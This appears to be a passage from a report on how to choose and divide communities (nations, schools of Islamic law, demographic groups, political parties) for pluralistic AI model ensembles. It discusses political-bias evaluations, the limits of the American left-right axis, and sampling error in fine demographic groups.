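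The best argument for using countries is practical. Governments count their residents, so pollsters can draw a national sample and correct it if it contains, say, too few young people. Projects such as the World Values Survey put the same questions to samples in many countries. Few religions or subcultures have comparable data, which makes it hard to tell whether a model of them is wrong. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that surveys allow large-scale comparison but lose nuance.

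Each side is right about a different use. A national survey is a sound target for a system that reports how opinion divides within a country, because the survey measures that division. The same survey does not justify a model that answers as "the Brazilian". If Brazilians split 55 to 45 on a question, a community model that always gives the majority's answer misrepresents nearly half of them, even if the survey is excellent.

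Good measurements are also easier to find for some countries than for others. Among the papers Chakraborty and colleagues surveyed that studied ten or fewer places, about half included the United States and India, while 70 of 79 countries and regions appeared five times or fewer. Choosing countries because they have data can therefore reproduce the same gaps as choosing whatever text is at hand.

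### Religions

National samples often miss religious differences because religions cross borders and divide internally, as Islam does. Sunni Muslims, the large majority, have four main schools of law. The Hanafi school is dominant in Turkey and much of South Asia, the Shafi'i school in Indonesia and Malaysia, the Maliki school in North and West Africa, and the Hanbali school in Saudi Arabia. Twelver Shia Muslims, the majority in Iran and Iraq, have their own legal tradition.

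Suppose a user asks whether a Muslim may eat squid. Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists generally say yes. Hanafi jurists generally say no, because fish are the only sea animals they permit, and Twelver jurists also say no, because squid have no scales. A single "Muslim" model would follow whichever school had supplied most of its training text, or give a vague answer. National models would not solve the problem, because most Indian Muslims follow the Hanafi school but those in Kerala mostly follow the Shafi'i school.

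Sunni authorities generally forbid egg donation because they hold that a child's parentage must lie within the marriage. In the late 1990s, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, permitted it under certain conditions, though other senior Shia clerics disagreed. Twelver Shia commonly choose a senior scholar to follow, who may live in another country, so a Shia couple in Beirut might look to a scholar in Iran or Iraq. A hospital ensemble with one model for Lebanon and another for Islam could miss the ruling the couple follows.

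Dividing Islam into schools of law makes it harder to find evidence of what the believers in each group think. Jurists' rulings are detailed and easy to sort by school, but scholars write them, and many believers do not know what their school says on a given question or do not follow it. Surveys reach ordinary believers, but often record them only as "Muslim", or at most as Sunni or Shia. A model trained on rulings can explain what a school teaches, and its operator should label it that way. If the model is meant to represent believers, the operator has to check its answers with them.

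The practical approach is to start with the whole tradition and divide it where its schools disagree on questions the ensemble will face. An ensemble that advises on fertility treatment needs to separate schools that permit donated eggs from those that forbid them. It can ignore the dispute over whether squid may be eaten, though a recipe assistant would need to account for it.

### Demographic categories

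Age, gender, race and education are attractive because surveys nearly always record them, but recent experiments suggest that they reveal little about what an individual will think of a text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets of texts that people had rated for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment, with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people in total. They trained three versions of a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating. One version received only the text, another received the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, and the third received the text and an identification number for the rater.

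When the model had already seen other ratings by the same people, their demographic details improved its predictions somewhat, but their identification numbers improved them much more. Giving the model both was not substantially better than giving it the identification numbers alone. For people the model had never seen, demographic details gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

A rare combination of attributes can identify a single person. If a collection contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, the model can learn to link those four attributes to her answers. It then appears to predict how Hispanic women answer when it has only memorised one woman's answers. A developer can check for this by testing a community model on members whose answers were not in its training data.

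Weak prediction of individuals does not make demographics useless for a community model, which is supposed to describe many people at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, tested this with three collections in which several people had judged whether the same text was offensive. They describe each judgment *y* as the sum of three parts:

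y = c + δ + ε

Here *c* is the general reaction to the text, *δ* is the shift associated with the person's demographic profile, and *ε* is everything personal that the profile does not explain. If the *ε* terms are independent with variance σ², averaging *n* people's judgments reduces that variance to σ²/n, but the shift *δ* remains.

For example, suppose half of all raters call a comment offensive, but 55% of one group do. With opinion split this evenly, a single rater's yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, ten times the group's five-point shift. The average of 400 people's answers has a standard deviation of only about 2.5 points, so the shift can be detected.

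The results fit this account. For models prompted without further training, adding demographic profiles left accuracy on individuals almost unchanged, at about 59%. The mean squared error of their group estimates fell from 0.263 to 0.230, and that of their population estimates fell from 0.191 to 0.132. Part of this improvement came from better estimates of *c*, the general reaction, which does not depend on any one rater's group. That part is not evidence that the models had learned how groups differ.

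The group differences were small. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same text. Two people from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%. On this evidence, separate community models for men and women would be mostly the same.

Language models can add demographic differences that people do not show. In the experiment by Borah and colleagues, models were slightly more willing to let younger people ignore a custom, although age had no significant effect on the human answers. Giving a model the participant's country and demographic details did not reliably bring its answers closer to the human ones. With these details, one model's average error in predicting how often people put preference before custom rose from 0.092 to 0.128,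 while another's fell from 0.278 to 0.217.

These experiments covered etiquette and reactions to short texts, so they cannot rule out larger differences on abortion, pensions or policing. Demographic effects seem strongest when the subject concerns the group directly, as Orlikowski and colleagues note from earlier research on LGBTQ people's judgments of homophobic content. Developers should therefore look at survey answers to the questions their system will face before using a demographic category. Sample size also limits how many categories they can combine.

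### Online communities and subcultures

An online community is easy to bound because the platform records who belongs and stores what they write. A developer can collect years of text from a forum without surveying anyone. Some forums also bring together people whom national surveys rarely identify, such as patients with a rare disease.

The drawback is that the text comes only from people who post. If 10,000 people read a forum and 200 write nearly everything on it, the model learns almost entirely from 2% of the readers. AlKhamissi and colleagues also warn that data from online platforms skews towards Western, urban users. The reason for collecting the text can bias the sample further. Chakraborty and colleagues found that researchers who build datasets for detecting harmful language rely heavily on social media because they need examples of abuse. A community model trained on such a dataset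 would learn abusive language as the community's normal way of speaking.

A developer who treats an online forum as a subculture may leave out many of the subculture's members and include outsiders. Deaf people who use a sign language, for instance, share a language, institutions and customs, and fit Young's description of a social group well. Many of them rarely write about being deaf, and a forum about deafness may include hearing parents and audiologists. Before naming a model after a subculture, a developer should compare the forum's posts with interviews or a survey of members who do not post. If the two differ, the developer should name the model after the forum.

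### Professional roles

For some decisions, people's duties matter more than their backgrounds. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* proposes using roles, such as clinician, administrator and patient advocate. People in these roles might share a nation, religion and age group but still disagree about a treatment because they have different responsibilities.

The paper distinguishes a role from both a demographic profile and an invented character. A role description should include the role's obligations, the evidence it may rely on, its relation to other roles, and when the person in it should defer or call in someone else. An instruction to "sound like a nurse" contains none of this. The paper also recommends that the system record why it consulted a role and avoid guessing a user's protected characteristics.

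Roles have fairly clear borders because a licence or job description usually determines who holds one. But their texts are mostly official, so a model of nurses may repeat a professional code that many nurses find unrealistic. Grouping by role can also exclude people with no official position, such as a patient's family. The proposal does not include an experiment. Shetty and colleagues tried role-playing models, which barely improved coverage, but they gave the models roles to play rather than the detailed descriptions proposed here.

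### Matching the group to the use

Countries are the best starting point for the distributional mode because they have known populations and comparable surveys. The operator can also use demographic categories within a country to check that the sample resembles the public. A system should give percentages for opinion among Catholics or nurses only if it has an equally good sample of that group.

An Overton answer needs groups that raise different considerations, and the groups that do so can change with the question. On whether to donate a kidney, religious traditions that disagree about the body, a transplant surgeon and past donors would add more than models of six countries or six age groups. For a dispute about taxes, political parties may be more useful, although the left-right scale has its own problems. If no existing label matches the disagreement, a developer can use people's answers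 to find groups with similar values.

In the steerable mode, the system needs a model as specific as the group the user has in mind. Someone who asks for a Hanafi view should not receive a general Muslim one. If a user asks for "the Muslim view" on a question where the schools of Islamic law disagree, the system should say so and ask which school the user wants. The language of the request should affect only how the answer is phrased, unless the user has asked for the outlook of a particular community that speaks it.

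An operator can mix these kinds of group in an Overton answer, but their overlap would distort a weighted average. A Muslim nurse from Pakistan could count three times, under Pakistan, Islam and nursing, while an unemployed Pakistani atheist would count only once. An ensemble that offers both modes therefore needs a separate list of groups for each.

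## The United States left-right axis and its alternatives

The default pool in *Modular Pluralism* has two community models each for the left, the centre and the right, one trained on news and the other on Reddit posts. Most of the training data is American, and so are the party registration figures that Feng and colleagues suggest as weights.

"Left" and "right" in this pool therefore have their American meanings. The American left combines support for redistribution with liberal views on abortion, sexuality and immigration, while the right combines support for free markets with traditional moral views. A pool built this way suits another country only if opinions there combine in roughly the same two ways.

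### Results by country and by pool

The default pool helped most with American opinion on poll questions from around the world. Feng and colleagues tested two main models, each with and without chat tuning, and measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' answers and national survey results. Adding the pool cut this distance by an average of 25.8% for the United States and 9.3% for Nigeria, the largest and smallest improvements among the seven countries they list.

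Adding community models to the untuned Llama 2 13B made its match with Nigerian opinion worse, although the Nigerian average doesn't show this. On its own, the model had a distance of 0.274 from Nigerian opinion, the smallest among the seven listed countries. With the community models, that distance rose to 0.296, the largest of the seven, while the American distance fell from 0.283 to 0.217.

Steering shows a similar tilt, though less clearly. Accuracy rose most for political party, by 12.8%, compared with 8.9% overall. The pool's political texts are a plausible explanation, but they should have helped just as much with political ideology, where accuracy rose only about 6%, going by the accuracies that Feng and colleagues report.

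They also trained a community model for each continent, using texts about local customs. On the global polls, the continental pool did worse than the political pool, with distances about 7% higher for Llama 2 13B and 2% higher for ChatGPT. A mixture of political and continental models did best, with distances 7% lower than the political pool's for Llama 2 13B and 5% lower for ChatGPT. The mixture also raised coverage of the relevant values in Overton answers from 15% to 25% with Llama 2 13B, and from 29% to 38% with ChatGPT. Some of that improvement may come from having more comments to summarise. On American survey questions, the political pool did best of the three.

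Models of continents did worst on polls from around the world, probably because their training texts described customs, while many of the poll questions were about politics. Replacing an American political pool with a collection of world cultures doesn't supply the missing political views.

Adding one model to the default pool improved results modestly. An Asian model reduced the distance for Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and an African model reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. Neither addition made the results for unrelated countries noticeably worse. However, if all seven models had equal weight, the six political ones would still have six-sevenths of the influence.

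### Whether economic and cultural views go together

The poll results could reflect American vocabulary and news topics as well as the axis itself. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) tests the axis more directly, using answers collected from 325,802 people in 99 nations between 1989 and 2014. It compares three cultural attitudes (on sexual morality, immigration and women's role in the workforce) with two economic ones (on social welfare and on private or government ownership of business), which gives six pairs to check in each nation.

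The American bundling of right-wing cultural views with right-wing economic views is not universal. The researchers found a statistically significant link between the two in only 7.4% to 20.8% of nations, depending on which pair of views was compared. Right-wing cultural views were significantly linked to left-wing economic views in 34.0% to 58.0% of nations.

Malka and colleagues describe the opposite pattern as a contrast between protection and freedom. Some people want both traditional norms and a government that protects them from economic hardship, while others want fewer cultural and economic restrictions. The pattern was more common in post-communist countries, in poorer and more traditional ones, and among people with little interest in politics.

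The correlations were weak, however. The strongest average among the six pairs was −0.058, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect opposite one. Squaring that figure gives the share of variation in one attitude that the other accounts for, about 0.3%. In most countries, a person's view on immigration is a very poor predictor of their view on welfare. Some attitudes were measured with a single survey question, which tends to make real relationships look weaker, but it would still be a mistake to replace the American axis with a universal one running from protection to freedom.

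The left-right axis seems natural, according to the usual explanation in political science, because politicians and commentators package positions together to build coalitions, and people who follow politics closely learn the packages. Americans who pay little attention to politics are more likely to hold a mixture of left and right positions. This matters for community models because journalists and people who post about politics tend to follow it closely. A model trained on their writing will probably show more consistent ideologies than the public has.

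A hypothetical country shows how this distorts a distributional answer. Suppose 70% of its people want generous welfare and oppose legal abortion, while the other 30% hold the opposite views. An ensemble has a left model that supports welfare and legal abortion and a right model that opposes both. If the left model has weight *w*, the ensemble reports support of *w* for both policies, but the true figures are 70% for welfare and 30% for legal abortion. Setting *w* to 0.7 gets welfare right and abortion wrong by 40 percentage points. Setting it to 0.5 gets both wrong by 20. No single weight fits both questions, however accurately the two models represent the American left and right.

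In the steerable mode, the main model must pick either the left comment or the right one, so a user who asks for the majority's outlook in this country would get half of it. An Overton answer would lose less of that outlook because it can list positions on each question separately. It may still omit the reasons that connect the majority's views, such as a religious duty to the poor.

### The second dimension in European politics

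Researchers who study European parties commonly add a second dimension to the economic one. It runs from GAL (green, alternative and libertarian) to TAN (traditionalism, authority and nationalism). The labels combine several terms because the main cultural dispute may concern the environment in one country and religion or immigration in another.

*Party Competition and European Integration in the East and West* (Marks, Hooghe and colleagues, 2006) uses country experts' 2002 ratings to place 171 parties on an economic left-right dimension and a cultural dimension running from green/alternative/libertarian (GAL) to traditional/authoritarian/nationalist (TAN). The American pairing of economic and cultural positions fit Western Europe fairly well. Of the 98 parties there, 81 were either economically left and culturally GAL or economically right and culturally TAN. The correlation between being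 economically right and being GAL was −0.64.

In nine countries of Central and Eastern Europe, the same correlation was +0.45. There, 50 of 73 parties combined left-wing economics with TAN values or right-wing economics with GAL values, and only five were both left and GAL. Marks and colleagues trace the difference to communism, which had combined economic equality with the suppression of dissent and alternative lifestyles. Reformers opposed both parts of that system, so they favoured free markets and personal freedom. Parties that appealed to people hurt by the change defended economic protection and traditional authority.

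Those ratings are over twenty years old, and several of the party systems have changed greatly. The ratings still show that the same label can go with opposite cultural views in different countries. A developer who trained a "left" model on American texts and used it for Bulgaria in 2002 would have got the cultural views of many left-wing parties backwards.

Two dimensions are not always enough either. In Spain, the Socialists, the left-wing Catalan party ERC and the more centrist Catalan party Junts can look fairly similar on economic and cultural scales. Yet ERC and Junts want Catalan independence, and the Socialists oppose it.

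### Models compared with real parties

Recent tests compare AI models with actual political parties and show what a single scale can miss. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had eight widely used models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary proposals. They used the parties' votes to learn how voting relates to expert ratings on the economic and GAL-TAN scales, then estimated each model's position on those scales.

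On economics, the models scored roughly 4 to 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, near the Dutch centre-left. On the cultural scale, where higher means more traditional, they scored 5 to 6, closer to the Christian Democrats than to the progressive parties, which scored about 1 to 2. A left-right measure based on economics would have grouped the models with parties whose cultural positions they did not share. In Spain, the nearest parties were the Socialists, ERC and Junts, which disagree on Catalan independence, so a close match on both scales does not indicate a position on that issue.

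Chen and colleagues learned these positions from at most fifteen parties per country, and a model that votes unlike any real party may land near the middle for that reason alone. Most of the models were small, and all are now old. The results are better evidence about how to measure political views than about how current systems would vote.

In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well ten models predicted the words in party texts, a method that needs no questionnaire. Across ten languages, they ranked five families of parties from 0 for the worst predicted to 4 for the best, so equal treatment would give every family an average of 2. Depending on the model, social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalists between 0.4 and 0.8.

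Conservatives scored between 2.4 and 3.1, above both liberals and the parties to the left of the social democrats. If the difference ran along the left-right axis, scores should have fallen steadily from left to right. Poor prediction may partly reflect unusual wording, so it isn't proof that a model misunderstands a party's views. But a developer who combined conservatives and nationalists in one "right" model could get good results for conservatives and never notice the poor results for nationalists.

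Even the order of parties along a left-right line can be arbitrary. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) compared models with German parties on 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official quiz for voters. They found a left-leaning tendency that was stronger in larger models. For a single score, they placed the five parties then in parliament at equal intervals in their seating order: the Left at −1, the Social Democrats at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the Christian Democrats at 0.5 and the far-right AfD at 1. Total agreement with the Greens would therefore count as perfectly centrist. The line left out the other seven parties in the comparison, including the free-market FDP, because they had no seats.

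There is less evidence from outside Europe. *Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gave six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the politician or party named and asked which was more plausible. The models made 600 favourable associations with Democrats and 48 with Republicans. In India, the governing BJP received both the most favourable and the most unfavourable associations. Forcing a model to choose exaggerates any preference it has, but these results suggest that the models' strong preference for Democrats over Republicans has no direct Indian equivalent.

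*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) used the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire with an economic scale and a second scale from libertarian to authoritarian. GPT models scored as libertarian left in English and authoritarian left in Pakistani languages, a change that the economic scale alone would not have shown. Some of the shift may come from the questions, because the study adapted the statements to Pakistani culture in the local languages but kept the original wording in English. Such questionnaires are also fragile, since swapping "agree or disagree" for "disagree or agree" can change a model's answer, according to research that Lerner and Yvon review.

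### What the axis is good for

Developers have practical reasons to keep the left-right axis, at least for American users. Researchers have already sorted large amounts of American news and social media by political leaning, so a developer can train left and right models quickly. Pollsters also record party affiliation, so developers can use polls to check the models and to set their weights.

Users also recognise the axis. The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that people overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular language models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change in instructions made many models' answers seem more neutral, and more users trusted them. An American ensemble without a recognisable conservative voice would invite complaints of bias, which would often be fair.

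The other advantage of scales is that they allow comparison across countries. Expert surveys can place parties from many countries on one economic scale, while supporters of the Dutch Farmer-Citizen Movement have no equivalent in Spain. Scales also outlast parties, which can collapse between elections.

A developer working on Portugal or the Netherlands does not have to use the American left-right axis for lack of local text. Lerner and Yvon drew on one collection of party manifestos and another of speeches in national parliaments, both sorted by party and language. With a third collection from the European Parliament, they covered 37 languages. Some samples are very small, with only 63 texts per party for Icelandic and Ukrainian manifestos after the researchers balanced the lengths. Politicians wrote or spoke all of this material, so a model trained on it would represent parties better than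 voters.

### Neutrality tests and US federal rules

AI companies now test their models for political neutrality, also using the American axis. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural disputes. One question is about immigration across the American border. OpenAI wrote five versions of each question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model grades the answers for five kinds of bias, such as dismissing the user's view, giving a political opinion as the model's own, or covering one side more fully.

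OpenAI started with American English and says early results suggest that the main kinds of bias are the same across regions. Even if they are, it does not follow that the liberal-conservative scale applies everywhere. A grader can detect a dismissive tone in a conversation about any country. But to judge whether an answer has left out a side, the grader needs information about which sides exist in that country, and American party platforms do not provide it.

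Anthropic tests whether its model Claude gives equally helpful responses to paired requests, one for each side of an issue. Anthropic chose 150 topics that commonly come up in American politics. Because each topic has its own pair, the method does not assume that economic and cultural views go together. But it treats every topic as having two sides, so it can't show whether a model neglects a third.

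Anthropic accepts that the measure is open to dispute. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes the company as saying there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Reported scores are already close to the maximum. In November 2025, according to The Decoder, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these figures measures how fairly the models treat Nigerian or Dutch parties.

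US federal policy gives AI companies a reason to care about the left-right axis. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Its example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a central dispute between the American left and right. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on putting these principles into contracts. The order covers only government purchases, but Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* predicts that the changes companies make in response will also reach their public products.

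It is unclear how far the order explains the tests. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's announcement in the context of the administration's campaign, and The Decoder suggested the test was probably connected to it, while noting that Anthropic did not say so. However, Anthropic had been reporting assessments of political bias since February 2025, five months before the order.

The order permits political judgments that the user has prompted or can readily see. The steerable mode therefore looks acceptable, because the user names the view. An operator who hid the list of communities used for an Overton answer would probably find compliance harder to defend. In either case, satisfying the order does not show that a pool suits people outside the United States. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) argues that true neutrality is impossible and recommends practical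 approximations, which require choosing the range of views to approximate.

### A left, centre and right pool for the Netherlands

The Netherlands illustrates the effect of applying the default pool to a country with many parties. Fifteen parties won seats in its 150-member lower house in 2023. The table sorts them conventionally, though some placements are debatable. D66, for example, could also go on the left.

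| Pool entry | Parties and seats | Differences that the entry would merge |
|---|---|---|
| Left (38 seats) | GreenLeft-Labour 25, Socialist Party 5, Party for the Animals 3, DENK 3, Volt 2 | Volt wants a more united Europe, while the Socialist Party is wary of the EU. DENK focuses on discrimination and is more traditional on culture than GreenLeft-Labour. |
| Centre (37 seats) | New Social Contract 20, D66 9, Christian Democrats 5, Christian Union 3 | D66 is secular and socially liberal, while the Christian Union bases its policies on Protestant belief. |
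| Right (75 seats) | PVV 37, VVD 24, Farmer-Citizen Movement 7, Forum for Democracy 3, SGP 3, JA21 1 | The VVD favours free markets. The PVV campaigns mainly against immigration and Islam. The SGP is an orthodox Calvinist party. |

Equal weights would give each entry a third of the influence, although the right won half the seats and the other two about a quarter each. Correcting the weights would not restore the differences within each entry. In 2023 the PVV wanted to stop accepting asylum seekers and to abolish the health insurance deductible. A "right" model trained on American conservative news would probably roughly match the first position but miss the second.

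Euthanasia divides the parties differently again. A coalition of Labour, D66 and the VVD legalised it in 2001, and the Christian parties opposed it. The centre entry combines D66, which has campaigned to extend the law, with the Christian Union, which opposes it. The right entry combines the VVD with the SGP, one of the Christian parties. An American "right" model would probably oppose euthanasia and so misrepresent the VVD, the second-largest party in the right group.

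If a developer trained the right-wing model on party texts in proportion to seats, the smallest parties would barely be represented. The SGP, for example, would supply 4% of the texts (3 of 75 seats). Its voters hold some of the most distinctive religious views in Dutch politics, and an Overton answer about euthanasia or Sunday trading ought to include those views.

Giving every party its own model would preserve these differences but tie the pool to one election. New Social Contract, for example, lost all 20 of its seats in 2025. A better starting point is to group parties by the disagreements that matter for the system's questions. The economic scale may be enough for tax policy, but asylum questions also require the cultural scale, and end-of-life questions require a division between secular and religious parties. The developer can then check each community model against the parties' recorded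 votes on relevant motions. If the VVD and the SGP usually vote on opposite sides of a subject, they should not share a model for it.

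## How finely to divide a population

Giving the Dutch VVD and SGP separate models solves one problem, but a developer can always divide a group further. SGP voters differ by age, for example, and those of the same age differ by education. Groups that are too large hide disagreement among their members, but dividing them too finely can make similar groups look different because of a handful of answers or a model's stereotypes.

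### What large groups hide

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a chat in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 American raters, 61 (59%) called the reply unsafe. The figure was 36% among the 25 White raters and 70% among the 23 Black raters. A single model of American opinion could report the 59% correctly without showing this gap.

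Checking the total does not reveal such errors. Wu and Bodhwani showed this with a model that swaps the opinions of two groups of equal size, which leaves the total unchanged. Finding the mistake requires comparing each group's answers with the model's, so the population must be divided and each part must have enough respondents.

### What small samples invent

Pollsters usually describe the uncertainty in a percentage with a 95% margin of error. If they repeated the survey many times, the result would fall within this margin of the true figure about 95% of the time. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the margin is approximately

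margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The table applies this formula to a survey of 1,000 people in which half say yes. The margin of error for the difference between two groups is larger than the margin for either group alone, because both groups' figures are uncertain.

| Equal groups | People in each | Margin for one group | Margin for the difference between two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 points | – |
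| 6 | 167 | 8 points | 11 points |
| 60 | 17 | 24 points | 34 points |

Suppose that true support is 50% in all sixty groups. By chance, the survey would typically show support of about 78% in the highest group and 22% in the lowest. A developer who built sixty community models to match these results would create a deep division that the population doesn't have. Reducing the margin of error to 3 points in every group would take 60,000 respondents.

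Real surveys are usually less precise than the formula suggests. In January 2026, Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, surveyed 8,512 adults and reported a margin of error of 1.4 points, whereas the formula gives 1.1. Weighting a sample to resemble the population reduces precision somewhat. A simple random sample of about 4,900 would have given the same margin as Pew's survey.

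By the same arithmetic, the 34-point gap between Black and White raters in the lynching example has a margin of error of about 27 points. The data are good evidence that the groups differed, but the true gap could be under 10 points or as large as 60.

### Partial pooling

A developer can use partial pooling to avoid either treating a small group as identical to everyone else or trusting its few answers completely. The University of Toronto's *hierarchical models* lecture describes this method, in which each group's estimate is a compromise between its own result and the overall average. Estimates for large groups stay close to their own results, while those for small groups move further towards the average. How far they move also depends on how much groups generally differ, which the method estimates from the data.

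Suppose support is 50% overall, and true support within a group typically differs from that by about 6 points. A survey finds 70% support in one group. If 400 of its members answered, partial pooling gives an estimate of about 67%. If only 17 answered, the estimate is about 54%, because a 20-point gap in so small a sample is probably mostly luck.

But a small group may really be unusual. If 70% was the true figure, partial pooling has hidden most of the difference, and it does this to the groups with the least data. A developer can reduce the problem by pooling a group with similar ones instead of with the whole country. For instance, the estimate for an orthodox Calvinist group might move towards the estimate for other strict Protestants. This assumes the developer already knows which groups are similar, so Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state such assumptions openly.

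### Intersecting identities

Separate estimates for men, women and each ethnic group can miss differences that appear only when gender and ethnicity are considered together. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989 for the way identities such as race and gender jointly shape people's experience of discrimination.

Homan and colleagues looked for combined effects of race and gender in 101,286 safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations by 252 people in the United States and India. Neither race nor gender made a clear difference on its own, but together they did. South Asian women were substantially more likely than White raters of either sex to withhold a "safe" rating, while East Asian women were less than half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe. If a developer grouped all women together, these two effects would partly cancel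 out.

However, the combinations improved the statistical model only slightly. Race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection explained 28.1% of the variation in ratings when the researchers treated them separately, and 29.7% when they allowed race to interact with the rest. Some of the groups were also tiny. The study reports that education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters, but it included only ten of them. That is a good reason to recruit more Indigenous raters, but ten are too few to justify dividing the group by education into two community models.

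### Demographic Pluralism

Some developers avoid the shortage of respondents by asking a language model to imagine them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, replaced the broad communities of Feng and colleagues' ensemble with an average of 32 demographic groups per question and country. They used no survey answers to build or adjust the system. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and chooses which attributes matter. Age and gender are always included, and it can add education, religion and ethnicity.
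2. The system takes each attribute's distribution in the country from public statistics and lists every combination, such as university-educated Christian women under 65. It removes combinations with a probability of zero and asks a language model to remove implausible ones.
3. For each remaining group, a model invents a typical person and writes one to three short opinions that such a person might hold.
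4. The main model answers the survey question once for each opinion. The system averages the resulting distributions within each group and then across groups.

In a Belgian example about Germany's influence in the European Union, the system invented Pieter, a university-educated Christian man, and gave him two opinions, one that Germany has too much influence and one that its influence is about right. Several opinions per group allow for disagreement among people with the same profile, which a single comment per community can easily miss.

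Public statistics usually give the share of graduates and the share of older people, but not the share who are both. The system therefore multiplies the two, which is correct only if age and education are independent. In a country where 40% of adults have degrees and 20% are over 65, multiplying gives 8% for older graduates. If only 15% of older people have degrees, the true figure is 3%. The plausibility filter can't correct this error, because older graduates do exist.

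The filter can also remove real people, and the researchers acknowledge that it may exclude genuine minority combinations. The published list for the Belgian question contains no university-educated Muslims and no Muslims aged 65 or over. Going by the published weights, this cuts Muslims' share of the population from about 6% to 2.5%. The groups are also less fine than you would expect from their number, since the system has only two age bands, 15 to 64 and 65 or over.

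Despite these faults, Demographic Pluralism came closer to national survey results than the original ensemble. Wu and colleagues tested both with four main models on 28,763 combinations of question and country, and separately on a subset about health and the environment. Demographic Pluralism's Jensen-Shannon distance from the survey results was 8.4% to 26.4% lower. For three of the four main models, it also beat a method that trains on real survey answers, but that method was clearly better for Mistral-7B.

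The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time. The table shows their results averaged over the four main models, with every group weighted equally. Lower distances are better.

| System | All poll questions | Health and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Full Demographic Pluralism | 0.274 | 0.275 |
| Several opinions, no demographic groups | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| Demographic groups, one opinion each | 0.357 | 0.314 |
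| All five attributes for every question | 0.284 | 0.362 |
| *Modular Pluralism* | 0.339 | 0.333 |

Across all poll questions, variety within groups mattered more than the groups themselves. Removing the groups raised the distance by 0.034, while limiting each group to one opinion raised it by 0.082. Dozens of groups with one opinion each did worse than both the original ensemble and a set of varied opinions with no groups. A developer who divides a population finely but gives each group only one opinion may therefore lose accuracy.

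Using every attribute every time, which is the finest division, worsened results the most on health and environment questions. One large exception to the averages was that, with Mistral-7B as the main model, limiting groups to one opinion improved the health results from 0.328 to 0.275.

When Wu and colleagues kept only the opinions from the largest groups, results generally levelled off at 20 to 30 opinions, out of an average of 88. In a separate test with one main model, adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender reduced the distance on health questions by 0.199, while also adding education reduced it by only another 0.001.

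Wu and colleagues also compared the imagined groups with the answers of real people who had the same attributes. They could do this for only 79% of the groups because 17 countries had no public data on individual respondents. For these groups, using several opinions per group instead of one reduced the distance from the real answers by 29.9%. This supports including variety within groups, but the researchers did not compare fine groups with coarse ones in the same way.

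Asking a model for several opinions doesn't guarantee that they will differ. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) describes a system that generates claims for each demographic attribute. For half of the survey questions, the claims for every attribute expressed the same view.

### Telling a group from a caricature

A finer group is worth having only if the model knows something true about it. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring whether naming the group brings the model closer to the group's real answers:

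Δ = D(P₀, H) − D(P₁, H)

Here *H* is the distribution of the group's real answers, P₀ is the model's distribution when the prompt doesn't mention the group, P₁ is its distribution when the prompt does, and *D* is a measure of distance. A positive Δ means that naming the group helped.

Suppose 60% of a group agree with a statement, and the model's estimate is 50% before anyone names the group. If naming the group raises the estimate to 65%, the error falls from 10 points to 5. If it raises the estimate to 85%, the change is in the right direction, but the error grows to 25 points.

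*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models this way. The models rated how intimate, offensive or polite a text was, first without a demographic profile and then as a member of a particular group. The paper compared these ratings with 43,402 judgments by 971 people, using a similarity score from 0 to 1.

Naming a group helped 10 of the 11 base models, which have not had chat tuning. It made little difference on average to the 12 chat-tuned models, but similarity rose slightly for White people, men, and people with a college degree or a high school education, and fell for Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. The drops were largest on offensiveness, at 0.074 for Black people and 0.087 for Black women, so dividing the population more finely made the representation of Black women worse.

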